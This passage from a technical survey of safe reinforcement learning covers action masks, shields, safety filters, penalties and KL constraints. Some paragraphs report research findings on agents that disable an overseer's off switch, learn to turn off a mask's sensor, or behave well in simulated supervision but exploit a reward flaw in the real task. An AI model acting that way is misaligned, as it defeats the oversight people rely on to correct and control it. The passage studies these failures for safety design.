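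Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to any rule that changes the agent's policy before it is executed, and a renormalised mask is one of their examples. The repaired SARSA is still on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, so they conclude that whether a method is on-policy or off-policy does not predict how an agent responds to the change.

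One test used a grid where an overseer can stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning or the repaired SARSA left the switch alone. Agents trained with ordinary SARSA disabled it, as did those trained with an evolution strategy, a method that compares whole policies by their total reward. On another grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves became random. The Q-learning and repaired SARSA agents drank it, because their training ignored the whisky's effect on their later actions. The ordinary SARSA and evolution strategy agents avoided it.

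A permanent mask affects what Q-learning learns. The convergence proofs require the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the probability of an interruption approach 1 only gradually, for example as 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state, and they warn that interrupting with certainty can prevent convergence. A permanent mask always blocks the forbidden action, so the agent gets no data on it. Q-learning then learns the restricted agent's values if the mask is also applied in the update target. Otherwise, the forbidden action's arbitrary initial values distort the estimates.

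Once the values describe the restricted agent, a state has a higher value if the mask permits more actions there. Suppose the mask on the cliff grid with the coin relies on a sensor, and a switch beside C turns the sensor off. Pressing the switch raises the value of C from 7 to 19, so the agent benefits from pressing it even if that takes a few extra moves. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. Masked policy-gradient agents should have this incentive too, since their updates follow the return they earn with the mask on. The definition of a safe action does not exclude pressing the switch, because the agent could still choose to stay away from the cliff afterwards. The designer has to forbid pressing it separately or put the sensor out of reach.

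An agent can also learn to get around a mask that depends on its policy rather than on the state. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, a supervisor simulated the agent before letting it do a real task, and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy found a policy that behaved well in simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task.

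### Dead ends and the largest invariant safe set

The masked Bellman equation needs at least one permitted action in every state. Boutilier and colleagues assume this, as does *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (2019). The assumption is reasonable for a recommender system that always has something to show, but a safety mask that bars only the last fatal step can easily leave a state with no permitted action.

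A cart is heading for a cliff. At each step the driver raises the speed by 1, keeps it or lowers it by 1, and the cart then moves as many cells as its new speed. It falls if it moves at least as many cells as its distance from the edge. A mask blocks only the actions that make the cart fall on the current step. At a distance of 3 and a speed of 3, the mask blocks accelerating and holding speed but allows braking, which moves the cart two cells. The cart is now one cell from the edge at a speed of 2. Even braking again would move it one cell and make it fall, so the mask blocks all three actions.

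| Speed | Shortest distance at which the last-step mask permits any action | Shortest distance from which the cart can stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 |

The cart needs 1 + v(v − 1)/2 cells to stop from speed v. At a speed of 5, the last-step mask still permits braking at distances from 5 to 10, although the fall is already certain.

The value function also needs a convention for states with no permitted action. One option is to end the run there with no further reward. Reboul and colleagues treat invalid actions similarly, sending the agent to an absorbing "cemetery" state with a value of zero. All rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so zero is the worst possible outcome. If every move instead gives a reward of −1, zero may be the best possible outcome, and the agent would then learn to enter dead ends to avoid further penalties.

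Another option is to treat the maximum over an empty set as minus infinity. Braking at distance 3 and speed 3 then has a value of minus infinity, and so does that state. The next round of updates assigns minus infinity to the states that lead only there. With an exact model, these updates would find every dead end automatically. But a learning agent has to drive into a dead end before it can learn about it, and a neural network cannot fit an infinite target. Kalweit and colleagues likewise object that infinite penalties can make training unstable.

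The usual fix, as with the drone in the wind, is to find the dead ends before training and build the mask from the remaining states. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) define the mask using controlled-invariant sets. A set of states is controlled-invariant if every state in it has an action after which the agent is certain to remain in the set. The union of two such sets is also controlled-invariant, so there is a largest one that contains no failure states, written Ω\*. An action is safe in a given state if all its possible next states lie in Ω\*. For the cart, Ω\* contains the states in which it can still stop in time.

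By construction, no state in Ω\* has an empty mask. Oh and colleagues also prove that no policy starting outside Ω\* can avoid failure with probability 1. If one could, the states from which it succeeds would form an invariant set, and adding them to Ω\* would make a larger invariant set, which contradicts the definition of Ω\* as the largest such set. An agent outside Ω\* may still avoid failure by chance.

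### When training under a filter finds the best safe policy

Oh and colleagues prove that, in one idealised case, blocking actions during training does not leave the agent with a worse policy than it could have learned, which designers often worry about. They consider a safety filter, a form of action replacement, and assume it is perfect, meaning that it always passes on a safe action and never changes a proposal that was already safe. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent learns in an ordinary Markov decision process where the executed actions are all safe.

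Oh and colleagues' 2026 theorem has three parts. First, the agent never leaves Ω\* during training, whatever its policy proposes. Second, any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with stable dynamics and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered problem. Third, if a policy's value is within ε of the best possible in the filtered problem, then running it through the same filter achieves a value within ε of that of the best policy that never fails.

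The proof of the third part compares two Bellman equations. The equation for the filtered problem maximises over all proposed actions, with each proposal assigned the value of the action the filter outputs, while the equation for the hard-constrained problem maximises over safe actions only. The filter maps every proposal to a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged, so both maxima cover the same executed actions. The equations are therefore identical and have the same unique solution. A mask that allows all safe actions and no others gives the second equation directly, so the conclusion about the optimal value also holds for masks.

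A policy trained with a filter has to be used with that filter. If the filter replaces "down" with "right" in cell C of the small grid, proposing either action has the same result and is worth 7. A policy that always proposes "down" in C is therefore optimal in the filtered problem, but without the filter the agent falls as soon as it acts in C.

"Best" here also means best among policies that never fail. With the coin on the grid, the filtered agent still earns 12 less from C than an unrestricted agent could. The prohibition itself causes this loss, so no training method can reduce it. The theorem rules out any additional loss caused by learning under the filter.

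The theorem makes several demanding assumptions, one of which is that Ω\* contains at least one state. If gusts of wind can be arbitrarily strong, however rarely, no action keeps a drone safe with certainty, so Ω\* is empty and the theorem does not apply. Oh and colleagues consider disturbances of unknown but limited size. A mask with a small risk threshold can still be useful in gusty wind, but this theorem does not cover it.

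Every training run has to start inside Ω\*. The cart therefore can't start three cells from the edge at a speed of 3, even though it has not yet failed in that state.

The dynamics, the rewards and the filter must not change over time. This condition fails if the brakes wear, if other drivers are also learning, or if a learned shield is still in training. Brake wear can slow convergence and also make the filter unsafe, because a filter computed for good brakes may permit a speed from which the cart can no longer stop.

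The hardest assumption to satisfy is the perfect filter. According to Oh and colleagues, computing one by dynamic programming does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. The tasks in their experiments had 40 and 72 dimensions, so they used approximations.

The convergence proof relies on existing results for Q-learning with a table of values and for certain actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a value function together. It assumes that the agent still tries every relevant action often enough and that its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. For large neural networks, there is often no such result to rely on. The theorem also doesn't limit how long convergence takes, so a filtered agent could take far longer than an unfiltered one.

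### What an over-cautious mask costs

Real masks usually forbid some safe actions because verifiers are conservative. The Bellman equation argument still holds for the remaining actions, provided every state keeps at least one. Training then leads to the best policy the mask allows. How much worse that policy is than the best safe policy depends on which actions the mask removed.

On the small cliff grid, the best route takes five moves and returns 5. If a cautious mask forbids the two cells directly above the cliff, the agent has to use the top row, which takes seven moves and returns 3. If the mask also forbids the two cells above those, no route connects the start to the goal, so the agent stays safe but can never finish its task.

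If in every state the best permitted action is at most c worse than the best safe one, measured by the Q-values of the best safe policy, the total discounted loss from masking is at most c/(1 − γ). This is because the agent loses at most c at each step and later losses are discounted. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10, so small losses can add up over a long run. The bound is of little use when a mask blocks the only route to a goal, because c is then about as large as the reward for reaching it.

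Adding a safety margin can also reintroduce dead ends. Suppose the designer of the cart's mask requires the cart to stay at least two cells from the edge, and removes from Ω\* the states at distance 1 without recomputing the rest. At distance 4 and speed 3, the mask still permits braking, which takes the cart to distance 2 at speed 2. Braking again would now lead to a forbidden state, and every other action takes the cart over the edge, so the mask permits no action even though the cart could have stopped safely. Recomputing the set with the new margin avoids this by requiring a distance of at least 3 at speed 2 and at least 5 at speed 3.

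## Theory: what the agent can and cannot explore

An agent that starts by choosing actions at random is more likely to find a good sequence if it has fewer actions to choose from. With ten actions, its chance of producing a particular five-step sequence is 1 in 10⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If a mask leaves four actions at each step, the chance is 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. The advantage grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, from about 98-fold for five steps to about 9,500-fold for ten.

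On the small cliff grid, an unmasked agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the shortest route in its first five random moves. Masking falls and moves into walls leaves one action in the start cell and three in each of the next four cells, which raises the chance to 1 in 81. These figures apply only while the agent chooses uniformly among the available actions. Training soon changes the probabilities, and in an unmasked agent it can suppress a valid action before the agent reaches the state where that action is needed.

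Masking unsafe actions also helps the agent explore later parts of an episode if those actions would end it. When every random step has a 10 per cent chance of a fatal error, only 12 per cent of episodes get past step 20. Pranger and Könighofer tested masks computed by a shield in two grid environments, with five runs per setting. The masked agents earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. The unmasked agent also reached a reasonable reward, but its violations continued throughout training.

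A mask also blocks everything the agent can reach only through a forbidden action. Suppose an agent starts in the first of ten rooms in a row, and a mask forbids the door between the third and the fourth. The agent can explore the first three rooms but will never see the other seven, even if they are harmless and the mask forbids the door by mistake. Longer training, an entropy bonus or a reward for visiting new states won't help, because they can only change the probabilities of permitted actions.

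### Convergence for permitted actions only

Q-learning's convergence proofs assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) splits this requirement into a nonzero probability of reaching each state and a nonzero probability of choosing each action there. Masking an action violates the second condition for that action and may violate the first for the states it leads to. The value estimates for the masked action and for any states that become unreachable never change from their initial values.

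The proof still covers the permitted actions when the mask is in the learning target. *β-DQN* (2025) contains a similar result for agents that store their values in a table. If the maximum in the target covers only actions that the agent has taken often enough, learning converges to the best values achievable with those actions. These values equal the true optimal values if the agent has taken every action often enough.

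A probability that shrinks towards zero can also end exploration if it shrinks too fast. Suppose an agent tries an action with probability 1/n on its nth visit to a state. The expected number of tries is about 14 after a million visits and keeps growing without limit. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the expected number of tries never exceeds 1.65, even though the probability never reaches zero.

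### What the agent's records leave out

It is hard to check a mask afterwards by using the agent's records to estimate how a less restricted policy would have done. The usual method, importance weighting, divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, which is zero for a masked action. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) states that the estimate is unbiased only if the policy that produced the records gives a positive probability to every action that the new policy might take.

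In practice, the forbidden action does not appear in the records, so the program never attempts the division and returns a wrong answer. Suppose the masked agent in C goes right 79 per cent of the time, and the designer wants to evaluate a policy that goes right or down with equal probability. Going right is worth 7, and each record of it gets a weight of 0.5/0.79, so the estimate is 0.79 × (0.5/0.79) × 7 = 3.5.

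| | Value of "right" | Value of "down" | True value of the new policy | Estimate from the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the foot of the cliff | 7 | 19 | 13 | 3.5 |
| No coin | 7 | −1 | 3 | 3.5 |

The size of the error is the missing action's probability times its value, which comes to 9.5 with the coin and 0.5 without it. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives the general rule that the bias equals the expected reward on the actions missing from the records.

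A better formula cannot solve this. If the agent cannot see the coin from above, its records have the same distribution whether or not the coin is there, so any calculation based on them gives the same answer in both cases. Dividing the estimate by the average weight, another common method, gives 7, which amounts to assuming that going down is as good as going right. The weights average 0.5 here when they should average 1, so we can tell that something is missing, but we cannot use them to work out the value of the missing half.

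*DOLCE* (2025) explains that trimming or truncating the data, both common remedies, can stabilise an estimate, but usually by changing the population it describes or leaving the missing cases unaddressed. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) proposes an estimator for records that lack some actions. Any such method needs an assumption that links the missing actions to the recorded ones, because the records alone are consistent with both versions of the cliff.

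A masked agent's records include any accidents caused by permitted actions, so they can show that the mask permits too much. But because the agent never takes the forbidden actions, its records cannot show that the mask forbids too much. A year without accidents is possible whether all of the prohibitions were necessary or none were.

### Trying, simulating or inferring

To learn that a forbidden action is safe, someone has to try it, simulate it or infer its effects from similar cases. Trying it risks the harm the mask is meant to prevent. Simulation and inference rely on assumptions that no one can check from the masked agent's own records.

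If the rules are fixed, an agent can learn whether an action is allowed by trying it once. Reboul and colleagues study agents that have to discover an unknown mask, and they criticise methods that treat a forbidden action as merely one with a low reward, because this mixes a signal that is certain with one that is noisy. In their civil engineering example, an action is a refinement of a design, and checking whether it is permissible may require extensive simulation but harms nobody. When accidents happen at random, an agent needs about 3,000 tries without an accident to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000.

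Learning by trying actions also assumes that the agent can recognise its mistakes and survive them. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), an agent stops taking actions that it has found to be catastrophic. The method assumes a discrete environment, few enough catastrophic actions to store in memory, and an agent that can identify a catastrophic mistake when it makes one. It may be hard to tell which earlier action caused a car crash, for example.

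Simulation assumes that the simulator reproduces the danger. If it leaves out ice, a million simulated drives provide no evidence about icy roads.

Inferring outcomes from similar situations fails at the edge of a cliff if the agent's measure of similarity ignores the edge. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that can consult a mentor. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that also pursue reward. Its agent mostly follows a default algorithm and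 asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The proof assumes "local generalization", meaning that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

Inference can also widen an existing mask. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts from an initial safe set, uses data to propose a larger one, and then tests the fixed proposal once on separate data. Without the separate test, the method could propose an extension because of a lucky run of observations and then appear to confirm it with the same observations. The method assumes that transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action, so data from one state can provide evidence about another.

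### Computing the permitted set before training

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes the shield once, before the agent starts learning. The method simulates every action in every state many times and calculates a range for each transition probability. If an action never causes a fall in 10 trials, the 95 per cent interval for the probability of a fall still extends to 31 per cent. The upper limit drops to 3.6 per cent after 100 trials without a fall and to about 0.02 per cent after 20,000. The paper's ranges are wider than these because all of them have to be correct at once with 95 per cent confidence.

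The method then calculates the lowest risk the agent can guarantee from each state if every transition probability takes the worst value in its range. The agent starts with a risk budget, such as 5 per cent, and the shield permits any random choice among actions as long as the worst-case expected risk of that choice is within the current budget. This is more flexible than a mask. If one action has a worst-case risk of 20 per cent and another has none, a budget of 5 per cent lets the agent take the risky one up to a quarter of the time. With a budget of zero, the shield works as a mask and gives the risky action a probability of zero.

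With 95 per cent confidence, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the probability of a violation within the initial budget from the first training step. The proof assumes that the simulator has the same transition probabilities as the environment. The designer must also know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability a possible transition can have. Otherwise, no number of trials could rule out a rare violation that has never occurred.

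Only the safety-relevant part of the environment needs simulating. For a Pacman game, the shield tracked the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost but left out the coins, which can be in up to 2²⁸ arrangements. This reduced the model to 4,624 states. Simulation can still take a lot of computation. Running 20,000 trials for each of the 1,125 combinations of state and action on a 15 by 15 grid would take 22.5 million simulated moves.

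The tests covered six small environments, each with three random seeds. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples gave such wide probability ranges that no shield could meet the risk limit. Where a shield was possible, the agents stayed within the limit, and with more samples their rewards approached those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents whose shield treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to distinguish a violation rate of 1 per cent from one of 5 per cent, so confidence that the agents meet the strictest limits has to come from the proof.

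### Updating the permitted set during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which states each action can lead to, and they estimate the transition probabilities from the agent's experience as it learns. Their method does not need a simulator that can start from any state.

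Every 1,000 episodes, their program updates the ranges for these probabilities and recomputes the shield. For each action, it calculates the worst-case probability of staying safe for the next 100 steps if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits actions for which this probability is at least 95 per cent. If there are none, it permits those within one percentage point of the safest action. At first there are no data, so almost every action looks dangerous and the shield relies mainly on this fallback.

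This kind of shield cannot distinguish an action with a known high risk from one with too little data, so it blocks both, and the agent never collects the missing data. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5 per cent of steps and choose at random from all actions. That makes about five unprotected choices in a 100-step episode, so there is no firm guarantee of safety during learning. When they limited random moves to permitted actions, agents eventually stopped exploring once the shield allowed one workable route. In two of the five test environments, this kept them from finding better routes.

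Each experiment was repeated 100 times. In one environment, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are riskier.

| Shield in the gravity environment | Reward of the final policy | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The adaptive shield was about as safe as the one based on the true probabilities, but its agent received less than half as much reward. Safety also depended on the shield's lookahead. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road and had no unsafe episodes, but its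 reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

Cautious estimates did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent found an imperfect route early in training. Because the shield had more data on this route than on less explored alternatives, it rated the route as safer and kept the agent there, even though a safer route may have existed.

### Learning a backup policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies together. The task policy is trained to maximise reward, and the backup policy to minimise the probability of ever causing a violation. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the risk of taking it and following the backup policy from then on. If the risk is above the limit for that step, the shield replaces the action with one from the backup policy, a form of action replacement. The limits for all steps must add up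 to no more than the total permitted risk. For a total of 1 per cent over 100 steps, equal shares allow 0.01 per cent per step. As the backup policy improves, it can keep the agent safe after a wider range of actions, so the shield permits more of them.

The safety proof assumes that the backup policy is already safe enough from every starting state and that the shield estimates risk correctly. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, the guarantee therefore holds from the start of training. A second version estimates the probabilities from experience, and its guarantee begins only after the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. For a game called MiniPacman, with 8,124 states, the proof's formula, with the settings used in the tests, gives a worst-case figure of about 18 trillion tries per action in each state, so the guarantee is of no practical use there.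 A third version learns the risk directly, much as Q-learning learns values, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited training.

The convergence proofs for the second and third versions also require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. An effective shield makes this requirement harder to meet, because it replaces actions it rates as risky before the agent can test them. If the shield wrongly rejects an action early in training, the agent may never try that action again unless the backup policy chooses it.

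In MiniPacman, the agent earns a reward of 1 for collecting a piece of food and has to avoid a ghost in at least 99 per cent of episodes. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

| Agent | Average return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without a shield | 0.989 | 39.6% |
| Shield with known probabilities | 0.995 | 99.7% |
| Shield with estimated probabilities | 0.063 | 98.4% |
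| Shield with directly learned risk | 0.912 | 89.4% |

Only the shield with known probabilities met the safety target. With estimated probabilities, the agent hardly ever collected the food and still narrowly missed it. Both learned versions did much better on a 400-state grid with lava, where more than 99 per cent of episodes were safe and the agent almost always reached the goal. Without a shield, only 37 per cent of episodes were safe. All these figures come from the last 100 episodes of training, so they leave out accidents while the shields were still learning.

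Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version for larger problems, which estimates risk by simulating future steps in a neural network model of the environment. In a navigation task with camera images, it reduced the violation rate from 0.056 to 0.005 but also reduced the return from 22.2 to 17.3. The safety of this version depends on how accurate the learned model is, including in dangerous states that the shield keeps the agent from visiting.

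## Theory: penalties compared with prohibitions

A mask makes an unsafe action impossible, while a penalty leaves it possible and gives the agent a reason to avoid it only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an unsafe action adds 1 to the agent's reward and causes harm with probability 0.001. If each harm subtracts a penalty p, the action changes the expected reward by 1 − 0.001p, so the agent does better without it only if p exceeds 1,000. In general, for a gain g and a probability of harm q, the penalty must satisfy p > g/q.

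The designer therefore has to estimate both numbers. If the true probability of harm is 0.0001, a penalty of 2,000 still leaves the action with an average gain of 0.8. To build a mask, the designer only needs to know that the action is unsafe, not what it would earn or how bad the harm would be in units of reward.

Even a sufficient penalty can take a long time to work. With a penalty of 2,000 and a true probability of harm of 0.001, the action is worth −1 on average. After 500 tries, however, there is a 61 per cent chance that the agent has seen no harm, in which case the average value it has observed is +1. Estimating the average with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 16,000 tries, which cause about 16 harms.

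Delay raises the threshold further. A cart that can no longer stop may roll on for several steps before it falls, and discounting shrinks the penalty with each step. If an action gains 12 immediately and certain harm follows T steps later, the penalty must exceed 12/γ^T to deter the action. With γ = 0.9, that is about 34 when T = 10 and about 2,330 when T = 50.

### When a finite penalty is enough

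Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, under certain conditions, there is a finite penalty above which the best policies for the penalised problem are exactly the best policies that never fail. Their proof divides states into safe ones, from which the agent can still avoid failure forever, and the rest, which we can call doomed, from which it fails within T steps whatever it does. The safe states form the set Ω\* that Oh and colleagues use to define a perfect filter.

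The agent never leaves the safe states if the best action that leaves them is worth less than the worst action that stays. The best safe policy never pays the penalty, so raising p does not lower the value of staying. The value of a doomed state falls without limit as p rises, because the agent is bound to lose at least γ^T p. At some finite p, leaving therefore becomes the worse choice everywhere. The proof gives a sufficient threshold:

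p\* = [R_d (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

R_d is the highest reward for one step in a doomed state. R_out is the highest reward for any step that does not end in a safe state. R_in is the lowest reward for any step that ends in a safe state. V_min is the lowest value of any safe state under the best safe policy.

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, with R_d and R_out equal to 1, R_in and V_min equal to 0, and γ equal to 0.9. If failure comes at most 3 steps after it becomes unavoidable, the threshold is about 6.2. If it can take 50 steps, the threshold is about 2,150. Raising γ to 0.99 lowers the 50-step threshold to about 68, because the delayed penalty is discounted less. But if safe states carry negative rewards, a higher γ can lower V_min and so raise the threshold.

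The threshold also depends on how the designer rewards the task. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for resting at its target, any positive penalty was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near the target at any speed, which also rewarded some doomed states, the penalty had to be about 111. When they subtracted reward for high speeds and thruster use, the penalty had to be about 136.

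The theorem requires deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards, a safe starting state, a limit on the time to failure, and exact values. When a neural network estimates the values, lowering the estimate for a state where failure is unavoidable may also lower it for a nearby safe state. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough in that case. They expect the result to extend to random disturbances if some set of states stays safe under all of them, and they expect penalties to harm performance if there is no such set.

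The result concerns only the policy at the end of training, not the failures from which a penalised agent learns on the way there.

### What very large penalties cost

A very large penalty causes difficulty in practice, though not in theory, because the network has to represent very large and very small numbers together. An error of 1 per cent on a value of −1,000 is 10 points, five times the difference between the five-move and seven-move routes on the cliff grid.

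Large penalties can also discourage exploration. If random moves give the agent a 2.5 per cent chance of falling in each of the two cells above the cliff, a penalty of 1,000 reduces its expected return by about 50 points per crossing, five times the reward for reaching the goal. An on-policy agent will then avoid those cells, even if the only way to the goal runs through them.

Massiani and colleagues therefore suggest using the smallest sufficient penalty and applying it as early as possible. For the cart, that means applying the penalty once it can no longer stop, rather than when it falls. This reduces T to zero and removes the exponential factor from the threshold. But a designer who can recognise those states in advance can also use them to build a mask.

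### Policies that stay random

The equivalence between penalties and prohibitions breaks down if training rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. Suppose the agent maximises its reward plus its entropy multiplied by a temperature α. For a single decision, the objective is

Σ π(a)Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a)

The probabilities have to sum to one, so at the optimum Q(a) − α log π(a) is the same for every action. This gives π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/α), a softmax of the Q-values. With a temperature of 1 and two actions that differ only in a penalty of 5 for the unsafe one, the agent takes the unsafe action with probability

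e⁻⁵ / (1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.67 per cent

That is about seven violations in 1,000 visits. The table gives the expected number in a million visits.

| Penalty | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 6,693 | 75,858 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 45 | 6,693 |
| 20 | Practically none | 0.002 | 45 |

Violations fall exponentially as the penalty rises, so a moderate penalty can make them very rare, but no finite penalty makes them impossible. If the unsafe action is more rewarding, the penalty must also offset the difference in reward. The coin makes jumping worth 12 more than the safe route, so a penalty of 17 has the same effect as a penalty of 5 when the two are equally rewarding.

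Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) extend this to whole tasks in *Viability of Future Actions*. They prove that with any positive temperature, no finite penalty exactly reproduces the constrained policy, but a large enough one comes as close as the designer wants. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, the most probable action in every safe state is itself safe. A designer can therefore make the trained agent safe by always executing its most probable action, although this does not prevent violations during training.

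The penalty has to grow with the temperature, and some programs adjust the temperature themselves. If such a program holds the entropy of the two-action choice at 0.1, the agent takes the unsafe action about 2 per cent of the time however large the penalty is, because the program responds to a larger penalty by raising the temperature.

Rewarding entropy can also make an agent safer. A state beside a cliff has fewer safe actions, so a safe agent can earn less entropy there and tends to keep its distance. The 2025 paper shows this on a grid where cells beside the cliff offer only three actions, as they would under a mask. A masked agent with a strong entropy bonus may therefore stay away from an edge that a masked agent maximising only reward would follow. In tests on a simulated pendulum and a hopping robot, Massiani and colleagues used penalties and executed only the most probable actions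 after training. Agents trained at higher temperatures withstood more random disturbance but earned less reward, and some of the hoppers learned to stand still.

### Limits on expected cost

Designers who do not want to choose a penalty can let the training program find one. They set a limit on expected cost, which turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process. Lagrangian methods combine the expected return J(π), the expected total cost C(π) and the limit d in one objective,

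J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

where λ is a penalty per unit of cost and cannot be negative. The program alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ, which it raises when the cost is above the limit and lowers when the cost is below it.

If the limit is zero, the program can never lower λ. A softmax policy always has some chance of taking the unsafe action, so its expected cost stays above zero and λ keeps growing throughout training.

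With a limit above zero, there may be no penalty that reliably leads to the right policy. *Safe Value Functions* gives an example in which the agent can stay safe for no reward or take an unsafe action for a positive one. The limit allows the unsafe action 10 per cent of the time, and the best permitted policy takes it exactly that often. But if the penalty is below 10, the agent does best by always taking the unsafe action, and if the penalty is above 10, by never taking it. At exactly 10, the agent does equally well however often it takes the action. A program that adjusts λ in steps may therefore alternate between too much risk and too little.

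A limit on expected cost also permits rare disasters, because a frequent small harm and a rare large one can have the same average cost. A policy that causes a scratch with a cost of 1 in one episode out of 100 has an expected cost of 0.01. So does a policy that causes a disaster with a cost of 10,000 in one episode out of a million. A limit of 0.01 allows both, so the agent may choose whichever earns more reward. Over a million episodes, the second policy has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster.

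Discounting the cost makes this worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, a harm with a cost of 1 at step 500 counts as only 0.0066, so a policy that causes it in every episode still meets a limit of 0.01.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Another way to restrain an agent is to charge it for departing from a trusted reference policy π₀. This is common in training language models, although Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, note that some recent methods omit the charge to allow larger changes. The agent maximises

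E[R] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where KL is the divergence of the agent's policy from the reference and β is its weight. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a Lagrange multiplier μ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

R(a) − β(log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1) + μ = 0

and therefore

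π(a) = π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimum multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward. An action with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward, so in this respect the reference works as a mask.

A tiny reference probability gives much less protection than a reference probability of zero. Suppose the reference takes an unsafe action one time in a million, the action earns 1 more than the alternative, and β is 0.05. The odds of the unsafe action are multiplied by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and its probability rises to 99.8 per cent. The divergence is about 13.8, so the penalty is 0.69, which is less than the reward the agent gains. With β at 0.1, the probability would be only 2.2 per cent.

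In *ReFORM*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) prove that any finite KL divergence from the reference keeps the agent within the reference's support. However, a policy can stay within the support and still have a very large divergence. If the reference takes a harmless shortcut once in a million times, always taking it means a divergence of 13.8, so a limit of 5 rules that out, whereas a mask with the same support would allow it. Lowering β gives the agent more freedom, but Zhang and colleagues warn that in practice estimation errors can then lead it to actions outside the reference's data.

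The order of the two policies in the divergence also matters. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* that KL(π₀‖π) remains finite when the agent takes actions that the reference never takes. Suppose the reference always takes a safe action and the agent could earn 1 more by taking an unsafe one. If the agent takes the unsafe action with probability x, its expected gain minus β KL(π₀‖π) is x + β log(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1 − β. With β at 0.05, the agent takes the unsafe action 95 per cent of the time.

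### When the reference is an imitation

The reference is usually a model trained to imitate people, not the people themselves. If the model uses a softmax, it gives every action a probability above zero unless a mask is added. Suppose people never take a certain action but the model takes it one time in a million. An agent that copies the model exactly then has an infinite divergence from the people, even though its divergence from the model is zero.

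Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a very careful imitator would make this problem worse. In an unfamiliar situation, such an imitator cannot rule out behaviour that the people it imitates would never show, so it gives that behaviour some probability. It gives more probability to behaviour that a short program can describe, because it weights simple explanations more heavily. Policies that earn close to the maximum reward can be simple, since "search for whatever earns the most" is a short program. The agent can adopt such a policy, even a dangerous one, while diverging only modestly from the imitator.

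Their theorem makes this precise for an ideal imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and halves an explanation's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. Every explanation has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts near-optimal pursuit of reward. If the counterpart's program is 30 bits longer, it starts with about a billionth of the original's weight. The two make identical predictions until the event, so no amount of data before then changes this ratio. After the event, the agent can pursue reward indefinitely while its total divergence from the imitator stays at about 21.

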